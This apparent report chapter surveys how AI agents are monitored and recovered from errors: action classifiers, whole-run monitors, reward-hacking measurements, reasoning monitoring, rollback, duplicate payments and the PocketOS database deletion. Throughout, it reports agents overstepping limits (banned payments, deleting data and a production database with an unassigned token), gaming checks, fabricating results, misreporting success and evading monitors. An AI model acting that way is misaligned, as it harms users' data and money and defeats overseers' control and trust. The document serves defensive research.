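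The agents improved too, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits in the request. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. An office manager would have to think of them, and might forbid early payments but forget to mention old price lists.

AmPermBench therefore partly tests whether a checker blocks actions when the user's limits are unclear. It is still an error for auto mode to allow such actions, because its own instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised.

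### Demanding evidence for each action

Instead of asking a model for a general judgment, a monitor can require the agent's record to justify each part of an action. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a monitor called ProvenanceGuard that does this. It skips actions that only read information and applies three checks to the rest:

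1. The tool must suit the subtask that the agent is working on. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. Every value that should come from the record must have a source there. A payment of $300 fails if the user wrote $30.
3. The record must support only one action. "Handle the payment request" could mean paying it or declining it, so the monitor blocks either and the agent has to ask.

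If q is the user's request, h the history of tool calls and results, and E(q, h) the evidence they contain, the second check requires that

for every parameter p with value v, there is some e in E(q, h) from which v follows

The value doesn't have to match the evidence word for word. For example, a rent payment of $1,700 follows from "two months" and "$850 a month". Text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email, is exempt. For the third check, a model looks for actions that the record would justify. It isn't shown the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't simply defend the agent's choice.

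She and colleagues tested the method with 11 language models on two sets of runs. They compared it with asking a model directly whether an action was right, and with putting all the evidence checks into one prompt.

| Average over 11 models | Direct question | Evidence checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, Agent-SafetyBench (148 faulty runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
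| Misses, WorkBench (62 faulty runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| False alarms, Agent-SafetyBench (34 sound runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interruptions, WorkBench (326 successful runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench runs came from requests with missing information, which the third check targets. WorkBench has a wider mix of errors, and the gain there was smaller. With GPT-5, the direct question missed fewer faulty WorkBench runs than ProvenanceGuard (2.3% versus 7.4%) but interrupted more of the successful ones (45% versus 13%).

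These results are weak evidence about long tasks. The runs averaged just over two steps, and most faults appeared by the second step. In a long run the record holds more facts, so a wrong value may be more likely to have a plausible source. The false alarm figure comes from only 34 sound runs. ProvenanceGuard also takes the subtask from the agent's own plan (which GPT-5 reconstructed for the experiment), so an action that fits a bad plan can pass. Each case took 3.6 model calls on average and cost about $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the direct question.

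*ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar method. Its judge receives the source of each value (the user, a particular tool or the model itself) and accepts a tool's value as support only if the user asked the agent to get it from that tool.

### Checking what a command does

A command's text may not show its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the project's settings make it delete the source code. The paper's monitor, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives a model a short report. The changes stay if the model approves; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

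The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, each paired with an identical-looking task in which the tool is harmless. With the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing that classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%, and reduced the share of harmless tasks with a wrongly blocked command from 3.9% to 2.0%.

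This works because the computer can restore the files. A bank can't run a payment provisionally, so Caper cuts off the network and reports only that the command tried to connect. The report would show an unexpected attempt to contact the bank, but not whether the manager had approved the payment.

### How false alarms add up

A low false alarm rate per action can still mean frequent alarms in long runs. If F is the false alarm rate and alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n harmless actions is

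1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, this gives:

| Actions in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 87% |

ProvenanceGuard's 14.5% false-interruption rate applies to runs of about two steps. At the same rate per step, it would wrongly interrupt about three quarters of twenty-step runs.

Most alarms will be false if dangerous actions are rare enough. If a share d of actions are dangerous and the monitor catches a share C of them, the share of alarms that are real is

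dC / (dC + (1 − d)F)

With C = 83% and F = 0.4%, this gives:

| Dangerous actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |

The 17% in the middle row matches the classifier's miss rate only by coincidence. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five in six alarms are false. A manager who had to judge every alarm would soon expect the next one to be false. Auto mode avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which usually has to make just one more attempt after a false alarm.

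The chance of a miss also grows with the number of actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of them, a run of 500 actions has about an 8% chance of including a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

In practice, alarms aren't independent. In the AmPermBench test, agents sometimes retried a blocked command one item at a time, and the classifier blocked those attempts too. At a steady false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would almost never happen, but a misunderstanding about one target can quickly cause three and stop the run.

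### Orders that pass between agents

An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, or subagent. The first agent's instruction then appears where the user's message would normally be. Suppose the invoice agent tells a payments subagent, "Schedule the cleaning company's bill for tomorrow." A classifier that reviewed only the subagent's record would find a clear instruction and an action that follows it exactly, but not the manager's ban, which would be in the first agent's record.

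Siu and colleagues treat the source of an instruction and its fit with the user's goal as separate requirements. The order to schedule the bill fits the goal of paying suppliers, but it didn't come from the manager. Current software often loses track of an instruction's source. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorisation, covers four agent systems that use a sender's identity only to decide whether a message reaches the agent. After that, the model receives every instruction as plain text, with nothing to distinguish a user's request from one in a document.

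When an agent in auto mode delegates work to a subagent, the classifier compares the instructions with the user's messages and can block the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case planted text diverted it from the task. This second check can only add a warning to the results, so it can't stop a payment the subagent has already made. While the subagent is working, the classifier also checks its actions.

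A written record of each agent's responsibilities makes the check easier. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) simulated two agents that each handled one security incident in a shared queue and competed for limited help. Each agent's login let it change both incidents. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs. A monitor model with the record of responsibilities blocked every such attempt, with no false alarms. So did a simple program that looked up who owned the incident.

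But neither monitor caught an agent that overstated the severity of its own incident to get help first. Each agent was allowed to change its own incident, and the monitors didn't check whether the new severity was true. In one run, the false severity made the other agent miss its deadline.

### Both invoice faults under a monitor

The old price list causes the same kind of problem, because the agent has permission for every action that follows from it. If an accounts agent used auto mode or ProvenanceGuard, the likely results would be:

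| Step | Auto mode | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 6: opens last year's price list | Goes ahead without review, because the agent is only reading | Goes ahead for the same reason |
| 14: drafts a payment of $1,200 | Probably allows it, since the manager asked for drafts | Probably allows it, since the invoice shows $1,200 |
| 17: schedules the cleaning payment | Probably blocks it, since the manager banned payments before approval | Probably blocks it, since the request supports submitting the draft for approval instead |

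The classifier will block the payment at step 17 only if the ban is still in the messages it receives. If the office has written a narrow rule that always allows the payment tool, auto mode won't send the payment to the classifier. The classifier must also be willing to block an action for lack of authority alone. When Yang and colleagues had stated the limits, the Codex checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. The cleaning payment could look equally harmless, because the amount is correct and the bill is due the next day.

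To detect the problem with the price list, a monitor would need information about which list the agent used. The payment system could require each draft to include the date of its price list, which would put that information in the tool call. A program could then stop the $1,200 draft by comparing two dates.

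## Reading the whole run to find where it went wrong

Checking the date on a price list works only if someone foresaw that fault. A reviewer who reads the whole run may notice the fault without a special rule, because the record contains both the list the agent opened at step 6 and the payment it drafted from that list at step 14.

A result check looks only at what the run produced, for instance whether the ledger is complete or a program passes its tests. A process check looks at the steps. An action classifier is a process check, but it judges one action at a time. In the invoice run, the three kinds of review would have different evidence to work with:

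| Fault | In the final result | In each action alone | In the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses last year's price list | Every invoice has a draft payment or a question | The agent may open files and draft payments | The prices compared at step 9 come from a list dated last year |
| It schedules the cleaning payment | The bank pays the right amount on time | Scheduling a payment breaks the manager's ban | There is no approval between the ban and the payment |
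| It can't open a delivery note, so it invents a quantity | The worksheet is complete | The agent may write in the worksheet | The quantity is in none of the documents the agent read |

A reviewer who reads the whole run still sees only what the program recorded. If the agent opened the old price list without listing the folder's contents, the record won't show that a newer list exists, and the reviewer would have to find the date suspicious to catch the mistake.

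### Runs that pass but do harm

Rahman and colleagues describe two runs that benchmarks scored as solved. In one, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and emptied the largest folder it could find. The build succeeded, but the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. In the other, the agent made up a result it was supposed to compute.

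Such damage was rare in their collection. Between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. Across all runs, the most common unsafe actions were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Many of these actions happened late in long runs, when the agent was short of space or other resources. One agent stopped the process that was recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

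Simple searches are a poor substitute for reading the run. A scan for dangerous keywords would have missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions. A better check of the final result could catch some of the harm, for example by confirming that certain folders still exist, but someone would first have to list everything the agent must not damage.

Fabrication is harder to catch from the result because the agent produces the output the check requires. Some agents wrote placeholder code, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check would detect it.

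### How often agents cheat

An agent is reward hacking when it satisfies a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. According to Metavert's account of the full assessment, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful runs illegitimate on tasks that take a person more than eight hours. At that rate, an apparent success rate of 50% would mean a real rate of at most 42%.

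METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide how to rescore them. An evaluation of about 1,000 runs, including this review, typically takes at least one to two weeks. Cheating that isn't flagged still counts as success, which is one reason to treat 16% as a minimum.

Cheating rates differ enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, with those for models outside the tracker's newest reports taken from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

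| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The run would have passed a check that measured only free space.

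The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These rates come from test scenarios, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat in an ordinary office. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked at 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%, though some sessions may be in both groups. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then told the user that the tests had been converted.

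### How a monitor reads a run

People can't read every run in full, so a language model usually does the first reading. The procedure is broadly as follows:

1. A program divides the record into numbered steps, each with the agent's written reasoning, its action and the result.
2. The program adds the original task and a short description of the setting.
3. It adds a definition of what counts as a mistake or as cheating.
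4. The model reads the steps and gives its verdict.
5. People check some of the verdicts to estimate how many faults the model misses and how many it wrongly reports.

An outcome judge decides only whether the run as a whole is sound. Other judges must locate the fault by returning the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The step number is more useful to the office manager, who might otherwise have to repeat all twenty steps. If the judge returns step 6, the manager can check the price list and every payment drafted from it.

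The definition in item 3 determines what the monitor can find. Under the definition Rahman and colleagues used, the cleaning company's payment could count as correct, so a monitor that looks for overreach also needs information about what the manager permitted.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a monitor of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The models had to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, under rules about what they could attack. The monitor read each run in full and labelled the run and its individual actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. In one evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible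 to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems.

The institute treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also thinks its own tool for reviewing runs may miss cases, although people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported.

Human reviewers can be unreliable too, so their judgments aren't a dependable standard for testing a monitor. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) avoids this problem by building shortcuts into terminal tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take those shortcuts, but it doesn't cover other ways of cheating that an agent may invent.

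### TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues released TRAVERSE, a benchmark to measure how well models locate faults, with 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. People marked the first mistake in 885 of the runs and found none in the other 538.

| Kind of work | Runs with a mistake | Runs without one | Average steps in a run with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 306 | 294 | 28 |
| Computer use | 541 | 180 | 35 |
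| Science | 38 | 64 | 12 |

The paper describes TRAVERSE as a selection from the larger collection of runs, but that collection has only 565 software runs and the benchmark has 600.

Six leading models read the runs and named the first mistake. The table gives the share of faulty runs in which they chose exactly the right step.

| Model | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
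| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The models' guesses were often close to the first mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps in 48.7% of software runs, which might be enough for a person to find the mistake quickly, but its average error was nearly seven steps. In the invoice run, an error that size could send the manager to step 13 instead of step 6.

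Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. The human annotators agreed well but not perfectly on where the first mistake was, so even a very good judge would score below 100%. For the science runs, the annotators also saw suggestions from a language model. They were told to verify every step independently, but the suggestions could still have moved some labels towards the models' answers.

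Faults are harder to find in longer runs. The best score fell from 63.2% on short science runs to 26.8% on longer software runs. Chance explains part of the drop, since a random guess would be right about one time in 12 on an average science run and one time in 28 on an average software run. The kind of work also matters. All six models did better on computer-use runs than on software runs, even though the computer-use runs were at least as long.

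TRAVERSE also tests whether a model can tell that a run contains a mistake at all. The catch rates below are from the paper, and the false alarm rates follow from its other figures.

| Model | Software: catch rate | Software: false alarms | Computer use: catch rate | Computer use: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

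Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. They measure detection by F1, which combines the catch rate R with the share of alarms that are right, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Three quarters of the computer-use runs contain a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 85.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.2%, the highest of the six models. On software, flagging every run would score 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. The models did clearly better than this baseline on science, where GPT-5.5 scored 80% and flagging every run would score 54%, but there were only 102 science runs and they were short.

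In everyday use, most runs would probably contain no mistakes, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. If one software run in ten contained a mistake, only about one in seven of GPT-5.5's alarms would be real.

### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a verifier called Scout on 1,904 software and computer-use runs in which humans had labeled every step. Scout is based on a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it is small enough to run cheaply.

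The labels mark which steps are wrong but not why. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write a step-by-step explanation, repeating this until its verdicts matched the labels exactly. Scout first learned to imitate these explanations. It then wrote four of its own for each run, and reinforcement learning rewarded the more accurate ones.

The reward has to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could score 0.5 by calling every step correct. The researchers multiplied them instead. For a run that contains a mistake, the reward is

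r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if Scout's overall verdict on the run is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a twenty-step run with three wrong steps, this gives:

| Scout's labels | R_c | R_i | Average of the two | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two of the three mistakes found, one false alarm | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

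V gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any individual mistake. For a run without mistakes, the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

On runs kept out of its training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger general models. It could also locate mistakes in the science runs, although its training included none of them. This suggests that the skill depends more on good examples than on size, and that some of it carries over to other work.

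### Choosing an attempt and stopping one

The researchers tested Scout's practical value by having it choose among finished attempts at a task. An agent tries the task several times, Scout estimates the probability that each attempt is correct, and a program keeps the attempt with the highest probability.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Success with one attempt | Success with Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
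| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (science) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Scout chose better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench gain is the most impressive, but it amounts to only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The size of the SWE-bench gain depends on which model Scout is compared with. The 75.6% is Claude Opus 4.6's score, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.8% with a single attempt, 1.2 points below Scout's result.

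Scout's training runs also came from a collection that included Terminal-Bench tasks and SWE-bench Verified, so BixBench is the better test of whether it helps with unfamiliar work. The gain there was 3.1 points, and the agent had to do sixteen times as much work, making sixteen attempts instead of one. If those attempts were independent, at least one would almost always be right, so the small gain means that either the agent kept failing the same tasks or Scout often failed to select a correct attempt.

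In all these figures, an attempt counts as successful if it passes the benchmark's result check, even if it deleted somebody's data in the process.

Choosing the best of several attempts is practical when the others can be thrown away, as in a test environment. Five full attempts at the invoice task, however, would send five sets of emails to the suppliers. The office could run the attempts on a copy of its systems and carry out only the chosen one, but a copy can't provide the manager's answers at step 13. Repeating the task also doesn't help if the agent opens the old price list every time.

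Stopping a bad run is a different problem, because the monitor has to reach its verdict before the harm. If the first mistake is at step m, the monitor needs d more steps to notice it, and the harmful action is at step h, an alarm is in time only if

m + d < h

For the price list, m is 6 and the agent submits the drafts at step 17, so the monitor can take up to ten steps to raise an alarm. For the cleaning payment, m and h are both 17, so an alarm raised after that step is too late to prevent the payment, and something must check the action before the agent takes it.

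A live monitor also has less evidence, since it can't see how the run turned out, and it needs more computing. Rereading the whole record after each of 20 steps means reading 210 steps in total, compared with 20 for one reading at the end. For a 200-step run the total is 20,100. Reading after every fifth step of the invoice run would reduce the 210 to 50, but mistakes could go unnoticed for longer. Each reading is another chance for a false alarm. Rahman and colleagues propose using a verifier like Scout to interrupt runs, but they tested it only on finished ones.

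### What the agent's written reasoning adds

An agent's actions alone often don't show why it took them. When the invoice agent made a payment despite the manager's ban, it may have lost track of the ban or chosen to ignore it. If it wrote "the manager wants to approve payments, but the fee is due tomorrow" just before paying, the reviewer has good evidence that it knew about the ban and chose to ignore it.

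In the session where the agent deleted a test, it noted the removal in its reasoning and added that most of the core functionality was intact, but it left the removal out of its message to the user. A reviewer who read only that message would have thought the conversion succeeded. From the actions alone, the reviewer would have seen the deletion but not known whether it was an oversight.

In an experiment at Anthropic, a researcher from METR spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. If the monitors could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded from its early 2026 assessment that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

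A model may be able to take a simple shortcut without writing anything first, even if it needs to write out a difficult plan. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to write, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of the unsafe actions they identified. In other AISI runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

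Asking the agent afterwards is no more reliable. The models AISI tested didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Written reasoning is therefore much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for clearing an agent. In a made-up example, an agent cheats in 10% of runs, writes something incriminating in 40% of those, and writes similar words in 1% of honest runs. An incriminating passage then raises the probability that it cheated from 10% to 82%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 6%.

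The evidence is also becoming less reliable as models improve, according to the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) and a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026). Reviewers will have to rely more on what agents did and less on what they wrote about it.

So far, the record of actions has been more reliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs in these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection, which is a good reason to store the record where the agent can't change it.

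## Recovering from errors and limiting their spread

Finding a fault doesn't remove its effects. Suppose the manager notices last year's date on the price list while approving the draft payments, after the agent has finished all twenty steps. Recovery then takes four steps:

1. Stop the agent and hold anything that is about to take effect, such as a scheduled payment.
2. Find everything that depended on the fault.
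3. Restore whatever a saved copy can restore, and compensate for the rest.
4. Resume from a point before the fault, with a note of what went wrong.

For the $1,000 paper order, the second and third steps give this list:

| Step | What the old price affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | The price comparison and the list of matches | Repeat both with the current list |
| 12 | The questions to the manager, which left out the $200 difference | Ask about it now |
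| 14–17 | The draft payment of $1,200 | Delete it and draft another |
| 18 | The ledger | Add a correcting entry |
| 19 | The note to the supplier | Send a correction |

The agent can keep the quantities it compared at step 8 because they don't depend on prices. A list like this is easy to draw up if the agent's record includes the source of each figure. The list may still be incomplete, because the record won't show that a colleague has already used the ledger entry.

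### Restoring and compensating

Restoring means returning something to a saved state, such as bringing back yesterday's copy of a worksheet. Compensating means taking a new action to offset an earlier one, such as issuing a refund or sending a correction email. A supplier who gets a correction email has still received the wrong note and may have already acted on it.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how much restoring an earlier state helps. Their system saves the agent's record and working files before each decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier saved state, write a note about the failed attempt and continue from there. They tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks. After each submission, a program reported the first failed requirement to the agent.

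| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent carries on without going back | 62.2% |
| Agent goes back, with everything restored and a note | 87.8% |
| Same, but the files stay as they were | 43.9% |
| Same, but the agent's record stays as it was | 65.9% |
| Same, but without the note | 51.2% |

Going back without restoring the files was worse than not going back, probably because the agent's record no longer matched the files. Starting over also did worse than carrying on. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents completed 83.1% of tasks when they returned to a saved state, 78.7% when they carried on, and 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with notes.

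A program alerted these agents when something was wrong, but the invoice agent has no such program. And AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

### Choosing where to resume

An agent that goes back too far loses good work, and one that doesn't go back far enough keeps the fault. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, use this rule:

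r* = max { i : restoring state i removes the cause of the failure }

The agent should resume from the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the error. In the invoice run, that is the state after step 5. Resuming from the state after step 8 would preserve more work, but the agent would still have the old price list open. To find the right state, a language model first narrows the search to a stretch of the run, then compares the saved states within it. With the full method, average success rates on long tasks rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

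The system also has to decide what the agent should remember after it returns to an earlier state. Yu and colleagues store the goal and any lessons outside the saved states, so that going back doesn't erase them. They treat observations from the abandoned attempt as history that may need checking again. For example, the manager's answers at step 13 are still useful after a return to step 5, but "the draft payments are ready" is no longer true.

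Restoring by itself often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues traced the origins of 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. For example, if the invoice plan says to schedule any payment due within two days, an agent that returns to step 16 will schedule the cleaning payment again unless someone corrects the plan first.

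Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgments. Almost none of the runs changed anything in outside systems, so the study can't show how often a restore would fail to undo a payment or message.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the office discovers the scheduled cleaning payment and restores the agent to its state after step 16 without canceling the payment. The agent has no record of having scheduled it, so it submits the bill for approval. The manager approves it, and the bank pays the cleaning company twice.

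Payment systems commonly guard against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a reference number that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the original result without paying again. This works for an ordinary program, which can resend exactly the same request. But a language model rewrites the request after a restore and may generate a new key, in which case the system treats the request as a new payment.

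Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat actions it has already taken. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank and an agent running Qwen3 32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials in which the program restored it to a state before the payment, and in none of ten trials without a restore. The test was small and covered only one model, but Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent programs and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once.

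Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that survives a restore. When a restored agent requests a payment, another model compares it with the log. If the recipient and amount match an earlier payment, the agent gets the recorded response and no money moves. If they differ, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues had not built this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes. For example, it might treat the second of two identical cleaning bills in one month as a repeat when both are genuine.

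### When the agent doesn't know whether an action worked

Duplicates can also happen without a restore. If the connection drops before the bank replies, the agent can't tell whether the request was lost, went through, or is still on its way.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how nine models handle a missing reply, in 25,930 runs on simulated services. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent a second request and both went through.

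Better checking can't fully prevent duplicate requests. An agent must resend a lost request to finish the task, but it can't tell a lost request from a slow one until the slow one arrives. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore sometimes resend slow ones too. Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

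Keys worked much better, cutting the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% when every service accepted them, even though agents weren't told to use them. Li examined retries of requests that were still on their way and found no duplicates among the 432 where the agent reused its original key. The duplicates came from 56 retries where the first request had no key and two where the agent had changed the key. Agents therefore rarely change a key during an uninterrupted run. After a restore they may have to, because the old key is no longer in their record.

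The manager can't rely on the agent's report to reveal a duplicate payment. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured recovery separately from ordinary competence. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, then calculated

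recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it)

Two small Llama models normally completed 83.5% of tasks, but recovered in only 46.7% of cases when the reply to a completed action was lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 normally completed 79.2% of tasks. They recovered in 21.5% of cases when the surrounding program just retried failed requests, and in 97.2% when every service used keys. The low figures partly reflect the retry rule, and the test covered only 12 tasks.

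The timing of the fault mattered a great deal. These are the recovery rates for the two newer models on four tasks where an action could stop halfway:

| How the program handles a failed action | Fails before any change | Fails halfway | Completes, but the reply is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries it | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retries it with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Checks first, then retries | 77% | 26% | 75% |

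The agent recovered from failures partway through in only one of the four tasks. In the other three, it couldn't see what had already changed or had no permitted way to repair it. An office that wants to be able to undo a half-finished batch of payments therefore has to plan for that before the batch starts.

### The PocketOS case

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using, and the backups. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident based on the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

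The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave it full access to Railway's control interface, and the volume the agent chose to delete existed in both staging and production. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

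TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. The recovery depended on separate disaster backups that Railway kept and the agent's token could not delete. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

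Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the programming interface, according to Tom's Hardware. The change makes these deletions reversible even if nobody is paying attention when they happen.

Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. An agent can type a name, so approval through a separate channel is stronger. PocketOS had also given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent still used a token that nobody had given it for the task.

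### Designing the work to contain errors

The office can limit the damage from a fault by dividing the work into stages and having a program test the output of each stage before the next one starts. The invoice task could have separate stages for collecting documents, comparing them, drafting payments and sending them. After the comparison stage, the program could check that every invoice appears exactly once and that every price comes from a list with this year's date. An agent that used the old list would then fail the test before drafting any payments.

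Drafting and paying should have separate logins. The agent's login could create drafts but not schedule them, and a simple payment program could send only those the manager has approved. This would have prevented the early cleaning payment even if the agent had forgotten or ignored the ban. The payment program could also build each idempotency key from the supplier's name and invoice number, so the key would stay the same after a restore however the agent worded its new request.

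The agent shouldn't be able to reach any other login that can make payments. As PocketOS shows, a login with narrow permissions offers little protection if a more powerful one is in a nearby file.

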